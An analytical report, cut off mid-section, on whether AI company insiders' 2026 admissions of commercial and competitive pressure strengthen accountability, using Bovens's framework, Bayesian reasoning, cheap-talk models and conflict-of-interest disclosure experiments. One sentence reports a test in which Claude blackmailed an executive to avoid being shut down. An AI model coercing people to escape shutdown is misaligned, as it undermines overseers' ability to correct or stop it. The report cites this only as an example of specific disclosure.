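# Do AI insiders' public admissions of bad incentives increase or reduce accountability?

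## The admissions, and what accountability requires

During 2026 several people who run or work at AI companies publicly admitted that their own organisations face incentives that can conflict with the public interest. In this report, "insiders" means founders, executives, employees and people who have recently left. Outsiders rely on these companies for much of what they know about the technology, so the effect of insiders' admissions on outside oversight matters. An admission could help regulators or journalists decide what to investigate. It could also change nothing, or make people trust the company enough that oversight seems less necessary.

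On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) about artificial intelligence. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spoke at its presentation, and the Vatican published the speech as *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026). Olah began by saying that all the "frontier labs" (the companies that build the most capable models), "including Anthropic", work under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He named commercial pressure, the need to keep pace with the best research, geopolitics, and the "older, plainer pressures" of pride and ambition. However sincere the people inside the labs may be, he said, "we will always be influenced by those incentives".

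Olah therefore argued that the labs need people outside these incentives who pay close attention and will say hard things. He asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", and he asked religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to look closely and push events in a better direction.

He gave no example of these pressures changing a decision at Anthropic, and no figure that would let a listener judge how strong they are. He also offered nobody a new power, such as a right to see documents or a say over the release of a model. He asked for the Church's judgement on the global poor, human flourishing and the nature of AI models, but not on the conduct of the labs. A papal ceremony is not a natural setting for an audit, but the speech still left critics with little to act on.

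Anthropic's own text, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), has the same sentences about incentives but differs in a few phrases elsewhere. For instance, it adds that the outside critics should "insist on safety", and it presents the appearance as part of a company initiative to widen the conversation about AI.

### Other admissions of 2026

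Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made a similar admission in January, in a 38-page essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted what he wrote after discussing authoritarian governments: "I think the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He wrote that the companies control large datacentres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They could use their products to "brainwash" those users, he warned, and their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". He also described the money at stake, trillions of dollars a year, as a "trap" that makes it hard for a civilisation to restrain AI at all. Amodei went further than Olah, because he described a harm that companies could do as well as a pressure on them. Shlomit Wagman (2026) presented the two men's statements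 together in an opinion piece five days after the Vatican event.

Amodei's other much-quoted remark came in February, when he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself with safety work, which he thought it did more of than other companies. The transcript Patel published shows that they were arguing about productivity. Patel had brought up a study in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but got less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic could not be fooling itself in that way, because it was trying to keep its revenue growing tenfold a year and had no time for tools that did not work. He was using the commercial pressure to argue that the tools made Anthropic more productive, and he compared the company favourably with its competitors as he did so.

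A few days later Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, reported the remark under a headline in which Amodei "admits his company struggles to balance safety with profits". That is a fair reading of part of what he said, because he went on to call the pressure to survive while keeping the company's values "just incredible". But he made the remark as an aside, and the journalist presented it as an admission. The article also reported that Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and that its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $14 billion. Those figures came from the company's funding announcement, which suggests that outsiders can learn more about the size of an incentive from ordinary business news than from an admission.

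Anthropic's most considered statement is in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values that the company wants its models to have. *Claude's Constitution* concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and "less commercial pressure", and that Anthropic works in a "non-ideal environment" of competition, limited time and resources, and immature science. It also says that the company has a commercial incentive that "might affect what dispositions and traits we elicit in Claude". That passage opens the part on Claude's nature, and the acknowledgements credit Olah with drafting much of the material on the model's nature, identity and psychology.

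The constitution is unusual in addressing its admissions to Claude. Anthropic accepts "full responsibility" for its actions, but its discussion of the non-ideal environment focuses on possible harm to Claude, and it offers the model a conditional apology. Claude cannot require the company to explain itself, and the document names no outside body that can.

People who leave also make admissions. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in early 2026, wrote in a letter that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and described an organisation where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Fortune (2025), in an article it later updated, quoted the letter alongside Amodei's denial that the company's safety work was "safety theater". Sharma sounds more pained than Olah, but the quoted lines are no more specific.

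Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has attributed the problem to competition between companies. In a conversation at Stanford University in May, which McDowell (2026) published with a full transcript, he called the present environment perhaps the most ferocious there has ever been and said that the labs were caught in a "prisoners' dilemma". Each lab gains by taking less care, whatever the others do, because spending longer on making a model safe means losing ground to rivals, although all of them would be better off if everyone took care. Hassabis concluded that some form of government involvement was urgently needed. He also wanted the rules to adapt fast and to draw on what the leading labs know, which would give the companies with the bad incentives a part in designing them.

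Hassabis also said, in Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". This matters because outside critics depend on such information.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged his company's power and its missteps, which is different from admitting that its incentives conflict. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported on principles he published in April, in which he opposed the concentration of power in a few companies and acknowledged that OpenAI has become a much greater force in the world than it was a few years ago. In August, he told TIME that "we clearly had some missteps as a company", as ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) recounted. A company can admit missteps while maintaining that its incentives are sound.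 A closer parallel is the 2024 open letter about the industry's incentives from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Among serving executives, the plain admissions of conflicting incentives come mostly from Anthropic, with Hassabis as the main exception, which limits how far anyone can generalise from them to the industry.

### Four features of an admission

These statements differ in ways that affect what an outsider can do with them.

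"We face commercial pressure" is too general to check. A checkable admission would identify a specific decision, date or sum. Anthropic has been specific about its models, disclosing that Claude, in a test, blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. But none of the admissions above includes a comparable fact about a decision in which money or rivalry outweighed other concerns.

An admission may be voluntary or compelled. People who volunteer one choose the words, the audience and the timing. When a law requires the statement, as with the risks that Anthropic had to set out for investors in its securities filing, the speaker has less choice about the subject and may face a penalty for getting it wrong.

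Insiders who stay at a company have a salary or shares that depend on it, and some power to change it. Those who leave give up that power and may speak more freely, though confidentiality agreements, remaining shares or a grievance can still affect what they say.

Last, the speaker may or may not give outsiders some power along with the admission. A right to inspect, a seat on a board or a veto over releases would count. A request for criticism would not, because anyone can criticise without permission.

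| Admission (2026) | General or specific | Voluntary or compelled | Speaker stays or leaves | Power given to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, essay, January | General, with one named danger: manipulation of users | Voluntary | Stays | None |
| Anthropic, constitution, January | General, but tied to one product | Voluntary | Company document | None |
| Amodei, podcast, February | General | Voluntary | Stays | None |
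| Sharma, resignation letter | General | Voluntary | Leaves | None |
| Olah, Vatican, May | General | Voluntary | Stays | None |
| Hassabis, Stanford, May | General, with a mechanism: delay costs a lab ground | Voluntary | Stays | None, though he calls for government involvement |

The rows are very similar. Insiders have chosen when and in what words to admit that a pressure exists, and have gone no further.

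### What they admit to

Most of these speakers describe a conflict of interest, a situation in which someone's own gain could bias a judgement that others rely on. The conflict exists even if nobody ever does anything wrong, so institutions often deal with it by changing who decides, without waiting to find out whether the person in question is honest. The Fletcher School gives an example in an article about OpenAI's legal structure. When a nonprofit owns a business, outside investors may take a share of the profits, but they typically get no seat on the nonprofit's board, because their interest in returns could bias decisions that should serve the charity's mission.

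The judgement that others rely on an AI company for is often about safety. The developer tests its own model, decides whether the results are good enough and earns money from the release. The commercial pressure Olah describes fits the definition exactly, and pride and ambition fit it too if gain includes standing. Geopolitical pressure fits less well. A company that hurries because it fears a rival country may sincerely believe that it is serving the public, but that belief also suits its business.

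Olah's claim that sincerity does not remove the influence is therefore the most useful point in the speech. If it is right, outsiders should ask who checks the judgement of Anthropic's founders, and with what powers, rather than rely on the founders being good people.

### Accountability as a relationship

The standard scholarly account of such checking comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue, and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

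Bovens defines some of these elements fairly broadly. An organisation can take on the duty to explain without being legally required to, as with a voluntary audit. Consequences can include fines, forced resignations or just bad publicity. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed amid coverage of allegations of nepotism and corruption. The forum can also leave others to impose the consequences, as when an ombudsman exposes bad management and parliament applies the pressure.

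Bovens is strict on other points. The explanation must concern past conduct and go to a particular forum, so propaganda or information for the general public does not count. Neither transparency nor consultation is enough, because transparency does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise the conduct, and consultation gathers advice on what to do next without judging what somebody did. Scholars disagree about whether accountability also requires possible consequences. Some would say that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, but Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions "makes the difference between non-committal provision of information and being held to account". This disagreement matters for AI companies because, on the looser view, a frank statement to a critical forum, followed by a serious argument, might already count as accountability.

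Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, which exercise public authority. A private company has no general duty to explain itself to the public. His scheme still applies to companies, because courts, regulators, boards and the press act as forums for them, but a company's duty to explain has to come from a statute, a contract, or a promise that would harm the company if it broke it.

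### The Vatican speech, step by step

Olah's speech meets only some of these elements. The actor is Anthropic, or the frontier labs together. The forum is harder to identify. The Pope and the Church can judge, and people listen when they do, but Anthropic does not answer to them, and Olah addressed most of his requests to the world at large. He also had no duty to speak. A company can commit itself to reporting, but he did not promise that Anthropic would come back in a year and do so.

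Olah explained well why well-meaning people at a lab might decide badly. But accountability in Bovens's sense requires actors to explain their conduct, and Olah mentioned no decision that anyone could ask him to justify.

The speech does more at the questioning step, since its central request is for outsiders to speak up. But this invitation gives them no right to an answer and no new information. Olah spoke of outsiders who can see what insiders cannot, which may well be true of moral questions. On questions of fact, though, such as which safety test a company cut short and why, outsiders mostly lack the information that insiders have. Anthropic had already sought outside views on its constitution, and the published acknowledgements list a bishop and a priest among the external commenters, but by Bovens's standard this is consultation rather than accountability.

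Olah's speech provides neither judgement nor consequences, though it could expose Anthropic to embarrassment later. A critic who catches the company putting revenue before safety can now quote its co-founder, and loss of reputation is a consequence under Bovens's definition. But the critic must first learn of the incident, and the speech doesn't help with that.

OpenAI's restructuring illustrates the later steps. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they permitted the company to restructure as a public benefit corporation, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not its profits, when they decide on safety and security. The forum obtained these written terms because it could refuse permission, and its leverage did not depend on anyone at OpenAI confessing to bad incentives.

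An admission may still help earlier in the chain. A forum can use it to decide what to ask about, and it can make the questions harder to dismiss. It may also do harm later, if listeners judge a candid company more gently than it deserves, or if lawmakers take candour as a reason to delay imposing a duty.

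## How much an admission tells outsiders

A statement is evidence for a claim only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if the claim were false. Under Bayes' rule, the listener's new odds that the claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of hearing the statement if the claim is true divided by the chance of hearing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is one, the odds stay the same, even if the speech is moving.

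An admission such as Olah's could be evidence that the labs' incentives conflict with the public interest, that those incentives have already led a company to do something wrong, or that the speaker's own company sincerely wants to resist them. The same words can be strong evidence for one of these claims and weak evidence for another, as some illustrative numbers show.

### Three calculations

If a listener is already 95% sure that AI companies have conflicting incentives, no admission can add more than 5 percentage points. Suppose companies with such incentives are five times as likely to admit to them as companies without them. An admission would then move this listener to 99%, and would move someone who had never thought about the matter and started at 50% to 83%. So a bishop in the Vatican audience may have learned a good deal from Olah, while a regulator who follows the companies' fundraising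 learned almost nothing.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a specific lapse happened, such as a company cutting short a safety test to meet a launch date. Suppose also that the company would admit the lapse with probability 0.5 if it happened, and that an admission would appear with probability 0.01 if it did not, perhaps because an employee misunderstood events. The chance of a true admission is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance of a false one is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. After hearing the admission, the listener should think the lapse happened with probability 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85%. The increase is large because the listener initially doubted the claim and companies rarely confess to things they did not do.

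A listener can use the same numbers to interpret silence. If companies admit half of their lapses, hearing nothing should lower the listener's estimate from 10% to about 5%. If they admit only one in twenty, it should fall only to 9.6%. Unless companies usually admit their lapses, the absence of lapses from the 2026 admissions is very weak evidence that none occurred.

The third claim is about sincerity. Suppose a company that means what it says would make a general admission with probability 0.8, and one that is only managing its image would do so with probability 0.6. A listener who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be 57% confident that the company is sincere if it makes the admission, and 33% confident if it stays silent. In this example, silence changes the listener's confidence more than an admission does, because the starting point was 50%.

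Ten such admissions from one company are weaker evidence of sincerity than ten independent ones, because whatever made the first attractive to an insincere speaker makes the other nine attractive too. If the ten were independent, they would raise a listener's confidence in the speaker's sincerity from 50% to about 95%, so the actual increase is smaller than that.

### When cheap talk works

The 0.6 figure for the image-conscious company is a guess, but there is reason to expect it to be high, because a general admission is close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that leaves the speaker no worse off if it is false or if nobody acts on it.

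Cheap talk can still be useful. In the game theory lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) describes villagers who can hunt successfully only if all of them take part. Each privately knows how burdensome hunting would be, and for a few the burden may exceed the benefit. If they don't talk, nobody hunts, because nobody can count on the rest. If they first announce "yes" or "no", and hunt only when everybody has said yes, nobody risks hunting without the others. Nobody gains by lying, since a false "yes" could only commit the liar to a hunt that isn't worth the burden, and a false "no" would cancel one that is.

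Communication is harder when the speaker and the listener want different things. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In an AI version, let m be how safe a new AI model is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The developer knows m, but the regulator does not. The regulator chooses y, how freely people may use the AI model, and wants y to equal m. The developer wants y to equal m + b, where b is its bias towards release. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from what it wants: (y − m)² for the regulator and (y − m − b)² for the developer.

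If the regulator believed exact reports, the developer would always add b to the truth, so the regulator cannot believe them. It can believe vaguer reports, in which the developer says only which of several intervals m lies in and the regulator picks the midpoint of that interval. This is stable only if a developer whose m falls exactly on a border is indifferent between reporting the two neighbouring intervals. Its preferred action, the border plus b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it.

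With N intervals, the lowest has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. That length must be positive, so 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The most informative equilibrium uses the largest whole number N that satisfies this condition.

When b = 0.05, three intervals fit, because the left-hand side is 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4. The borders fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. These three vague messages make the regulator's expected loss about 81% lower than if the developer said nothing. When b = 0.3, even two intervals are too many, so the developer's words carry no information. Communication can also fail when b is small because, as Dean points out, there is always another equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores it.

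The intervals also differ in width, and bad news is more precise than good news when the speaker would prefer to give good news. At b = 0.05, "this model is dangerous" places m within a range 0.13 wide, while the range for "this model is safe" covers more than half the scale.

The regulator in this model knows the developer's bias, b, from the start, and the developer knows that the regulator knows, so announcing the bias would change nothing. The developer would still want y to be too high, the regulator would still allow for that, and the messages would stay as vague as before. The difference in aims limits communication, and admitting the difference doesn't remove it. To learn more, the regulator needs either a smaller b or some way of checking m for itself.

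### When the bias is uncertain

Outsiders do not know exactly how strongly an AI company's interests bias its judgement, or always in which direction. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compared requiring an expert to reveal such a bias with letting the expert convey it only through cheap talk. In many of the cases they studied, both the expert and the listener did better without the requirement. Hiding the bias let the more biased type of expert communicate more precisely, and it could do the same for the less biased type when the two types leaned in opposite directions.

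A small example with the same scale and losses as before shows how this can happen. Suppose the developer is equally likely to have a bias of 0.3 upwards or 0.3 downwards. If a rule reveals the direction, the bias is too large for any informative communication, and the regulator can only choose 0.5. If the direction stays hidden, two messages can be informative. The upward-biased developer says "safe" whenever m is above 0.2, and the downward-biased one says it only when m is above 0.8. The regulator should then choose 0.66 on hearing "safe" and 0.34 on hearing "dangerous". The regulator's expected loss falls by about 31%, and the developer does better too. Neither type can fully exploit the regulator, because the regulator's response allows for the developer being the other type.

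Some critics suspect AI developers of exaggerating danger, either to advertise how powerful their products are or to attract rules that would burden smaller rivals. A listener who hears a developer call its model dangerous may therefore not know whether the real danger is greater or smaller than the developer says.

Still, the result applies more to disclosure rules than to speeches, because the rule in Li and Madarász's comparison reliably reveals the bias. Olah did not say how strong the pressures were, and listeners had only his word, so his speech is one of the cases where an expert can convey the bias only by cheap talk. Li and Madarász also assume that listeners calculate perfectly, which real listeners do not.

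Knowing about a bias can also lead a listener to read too much into silence. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may simply have no information. A listener who does not know the expert's bias takes silence fairly neutrally. One who knows that the expert leans upwards suspects that silence hides bad news, and overcorrects when there was no news to hide. For an AI company, the equivalent would be a missing test result that outsiders take for a buried failure when nobody ran the test. (They might reasonably be annoyed about that as well.)

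The opposite mistake, interpreting silence too favourably, may be the greater danger with a company known for candour. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a 2026 working paper, studies people who decide whether to disclose private information when their audience has already seen a related public signal. In a laboratory experiment, when the signal was more favourable, the informed participants disclosed less and the audience interpreted their silence more favourably. The audience could end up knowing less than it would have without the signal. A reputation for frankness might have the same effect by making a company's silence about particular decisions look innocent. The experiment did not involve companies or admissions, so this is a conjecture, but journalists could test it by asking candid companies for details of those decisions.

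### Speaking against one's own interest

The best argument for believing insiders is that they seem to be speaking against their own interest. Psychologists have found that this makes speakers considerably more credible to listeners.

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave people a newspaper interview in which either a habitual criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter on persuasion, uses the study to illustrate that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

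Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied the reasoning behind this in 1978. Their participants received a speech in which a politician attacked a company for polluting a river. Some had learned beforehand that the politician had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters, so they expected a defence of the company. Others expected the attack because the politician had an environmentalist background or audience. Everyone received the same speech, but those it surprised thought the speaker less biased and changed their own opinions more.

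Both findings fit Bayes' rule. Listeners ask why someone would make a statement. If self-interest or a wish to please the audience can explain it, the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is near one. Without such a motive, the most likely explanation is that the statement is true.

By this standard, it matters that Olah spoke at the Vatican. An audience gathered for an encyclical on AI was likely to welcome a technologist who said the labs need moral criticism. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's results suggest that the same words would have been more convincing if he had said them to Anthropic's investors.

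It is also unclear whether such admissions go against an AI founder's interest. The criminal in the 1966 study would have been worse off if people had done as he asked, but a founder who asks for informed critics loses little if critics come forward, unless they also gain access to documents or a say over releases. A founder who says every frontier lab faces the same pressures mostly embarrasses competitors, especially if the founder's own company has a better reputation for safety. Amodei's podcast remark, for example, came with a comparison that flattered Anthropic.

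Some of Anthropic's critics go further and dismiss its warnings about its own models as marketing. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, a 2026 Stratechery commentary, is at first sympathetic to that view. Anthropic had described one model as too dangerous to release to the public, then released a version with guardrails two months later. The commentary nevertheless concludes that the company believes what it says and that the belief happens to serve it well, a fit between principle and profit that Stratechery calls "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". The safety mission helps Anthropic recruit researchers, and the company has given safety reasons for commercially useful policies, such as keeping customers' data for 30 days.

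If that is right, asking whether Anthropic is sincere will not settle much, because a sincere company and a calculating one would make the same statements. But the argument works better for warnings about the technology than for admissions about incentives. A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers that the model is powerful, whereas admitting that money may sway its decisions does not promote the product and gives opponents something to quote. The admission may still help with hiring and please people who like candour, so it probably does the company little net harm and could well benefit it.

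Even a statement that truly goes against the speaker's interest is evidence only for what it asserts. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams measured opinions about the courts, so their study doesn't show that a criminal who favours strict courts has reformed. Similarly, Olah's words are good evidence that the labs face bad incentives, which most informed listeners already believed. They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic will resist those incentives, but an audience impressed by his honesty could easily infer the second from the first.

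### What would make an admission costly

Outsiders could learn more about a speaker's intentions from an admission if an insincere company would lose too much by making it. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down or fails to keep its word. The report takes four kinds of cost from the study of international relations and gives examples of each. The last column below extends them to admissions.

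| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | An admission that would carry the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models | Naming a test that the company cut short, with a date for publishing the full results |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | Describing a lapse serious enough to lose customers |
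| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification of AI systems | Paying for years of outside review of the problem admitted |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can earn the money back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily | Leaving money with a third party, which returns it if an auditor finds that the company kept its promise |

Having to give something up to make an admission helps the listener only if it deters strategic companies more than sincere ones. In the earlier example, 80% of sincere companies and 60% of strategic ones made the admission. Suppose this requirement cuts those figures to 50% and 10%. Fewer companies would make the admission, but a listener who began undecided would be 83% confident that one that did was sincere. If the figures instead fell to 30% of sincere companies and 50% of strategic ones, the listener would be only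 38% confident, so the admission would count against the company.

That second outcome is possible when the insincere have more to gain from being trusted. Patell and Guest (2026) make this argument about governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. A sunk cost would not convince them, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm, and so would willingly bear it. Installment costs have the same weakness. Tying hands and reducible costs are better in principle because they penalise the betrayal itself, but the penalty has to exceed what the betrayer would gain.

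The comparison with states applies to companies when the prize is very large, although customers, courts and governments can punish companies in ways that nobody could punish a dominant superpower. Outsiders would learn very little from a forfeit of a few million dollars when the prize is the trillions a year that Amodei described. Patell and Guest also warn that intentions can change after the signal, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. A founder can speak honestly in May about a company whose board, investors and market position will have changed by the time it makes the decision that matters.

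An admission also tells outsiders more when they can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable claims at the other, where a speaker may keep quiet but cannot lie. A company moves towards the verifiable end when it names the decision, gives the date and lets an outsider see the records. Legal liability for false statements moves it in the same direction by penalizing lies.

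*Decoding Intentions* also credited Anthropic with sending a costly signal by holding back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, which meant giving up possible revenue. Amodei has since said that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. Outsiders can check the order of the releases, but they have to take the motive on trust.

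Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The report compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic and described "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have spurred. According to Fortune (2024), Toner later said that Altman responded by lying to other board members to try to push her off the board; OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. If her account is accurate, she risked her seat by publishing a criticism that named companies and products. None of the executives who made the general admissions of 2026 appears to have taken a comparable risk.

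## What disclosing a conflict does to the person who discloses

Disclosing a conflict of interest may change how people behave afterwards, as well as what their listeners believe. They might take more care because others are watching, or less care because they have given fair warning. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments with advisers who earn more when their clients make a particular mistake. In these experiments, disclosure means the client learns how the adviser earns money, usually because the researchers require it.

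### The coin-jar experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) and that Cain described in full in a dissertation of the same name. The researchers divided 147 Carnegie Mellon students into advisers and estimators. The estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and had to guess its value. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value on a form. An experimenter shuffled the forms before giving them to the estimators, so nobody kept the same partner throughout.

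Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for larger errors, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, so they also wanted an accurate guess, and the form included a note about this for the estimator. The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Half of these advisers had to disclose their pay in a note in large, bold, underlined type directly below their advice. The other half gave advice without a note.

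The advisers also privately recorded their own best estimate of each jar's value and could earn up to $2 for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisers recommended with what they believed. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
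| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice of conflicted advisers by $4.00, and the gap between their advice and their private estimates more than doubled, from $3.32 to $7.10. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimators allowed for the conflict to some extent, since their guesses rose by only $1.33. But their errors grew, and they earned about a fifth less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, while the advisers earned about a quarter more. Both differences in earnings fell just short of statistical significance.

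The result is complicated because the students tended to undervalue the jars even when they had no reason to mislead anyone, so exaggerated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. With disclosure, the average guess came within two cents of the average true value, but the estimators still lost money because individual guesses were further from the true values. When the researchers recalculated everyone's pay as if each jar were worth what the unconflicted advisers had thought, the estimators' loss and the advisers' gain from disclosure both became significant.

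Cain's dissertation also reports an experiment designed to avoid this problem, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser kept the same client for all four houses and had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict about $255,000. Clients now discounted the advice significantly, and usually in the right direction, but disclosure still affected earnings much as it had with the coins.

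Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same pattern with a different task. Advisers knew that a large grid contained 409 filled dots, while the clients saw only a small corner of it. Conflicted advisers overstated the number by 29 dots on average when the client did not know how they were paid, and by 92 when the client did. The advisers knew the right number, so poor guesswork cannot explain the difference.

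### Calculation or conscience

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why disclosure makes advice worse. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the client to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading a client who has been warned.

After disclosing a conflict, a purely strategic adviser and one who feels licensed to exaggerate can give identical advice. Suppose that before disclosure, an adviser wants the client to guess $20 and expects the client to knock $2 off any suggestion, so the adviser suggests $22. After disclosure, a purely strategic adviser who now expects a $4 discount suggests $24, still aiming for a guess of $20. An adviser who feels licensed might still expect a $2 discount but feel free to aim for $22, and would also suggest $24. The coin-jar results cannot distinguish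 between these advisers.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, used two of their four studies to examine the mechanisms. They asked advisers how ethical it would be to knowingly recommend a wrong number for the jelly beans in a jar. Advisers objected less to biased advice when the client knew about the conflict. Moral licensing predicts this result, whereas strategy alone does not require it. Still, people who have decided to exaggerate for strategic reasons may also adopt an ethical view that excuses it. The advisers may also have been right, since misleading someone who has been warned is arguably less bad. The ratings make it likely that conscience plays some part, but they don't show how much of the extra $4.00 it explains.

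The distinction matters outside the laboratory because strategic exaggeration requires an audience whose scepticism the speaker wants to overcome, while moral licensing requires only that the speaker feels better about acting badly. Moral licensing could therefore affect decisions that no audience hears about.

### How well moral licensing has held up

The broader idea of a moral licence comes from research on prejudice. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) gave some participants a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements. These participants were later more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another experiment, people who had first been able to pick a woman or an African American for a job were later more likely to express preferences that could be taken for prejudice. Psychologists have suggested that a good deed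 may count as credit that offsets a later bad one, or may serve as a credential that makes a later, ambiguous act look innocent.

The broader research bears only indirectly on the coin-jar experiment, where the advisers had done nothing good, since the researchers required the disclosure. If those advisers felt licensed, it was because the client had been warned. The research bears more directly on the worry about AI insiders, who volunteer their admissions and might feel honest for having made them.

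Early reviews suggested a modest but dependable effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an average difference between the groups of 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had done a good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

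Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that journals had favoured positive results. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) applied two corrections to a similar set of studies. The first uses the relationship between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and gave an effect of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The second estimates how likely researchers are to publish a non-significant result, and gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high.

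Newer experiments have mostly found less support for the theory. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a large replication of Monin and Miller's work across many laboratories, which found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the 2001 experiments with 932 Americans as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before anyone collects the data. They found almost no effect in the scenario about ethnicity and an effect in the opposite direction in the one about gender.

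The most damaging evidence against licensing comes from *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), which repeated a random sample of published studies online with two and a half times as many participants. Of the 25 original findings, 73% showed licensing, compared with only 8% of the replications. In 20% of the replications a good deed led to better behaviour afterwards, and the other 72% showed no effect. The original studies were also far too small, as a typical one had about one chance in nine of detecting an effect of the size that the replications found.

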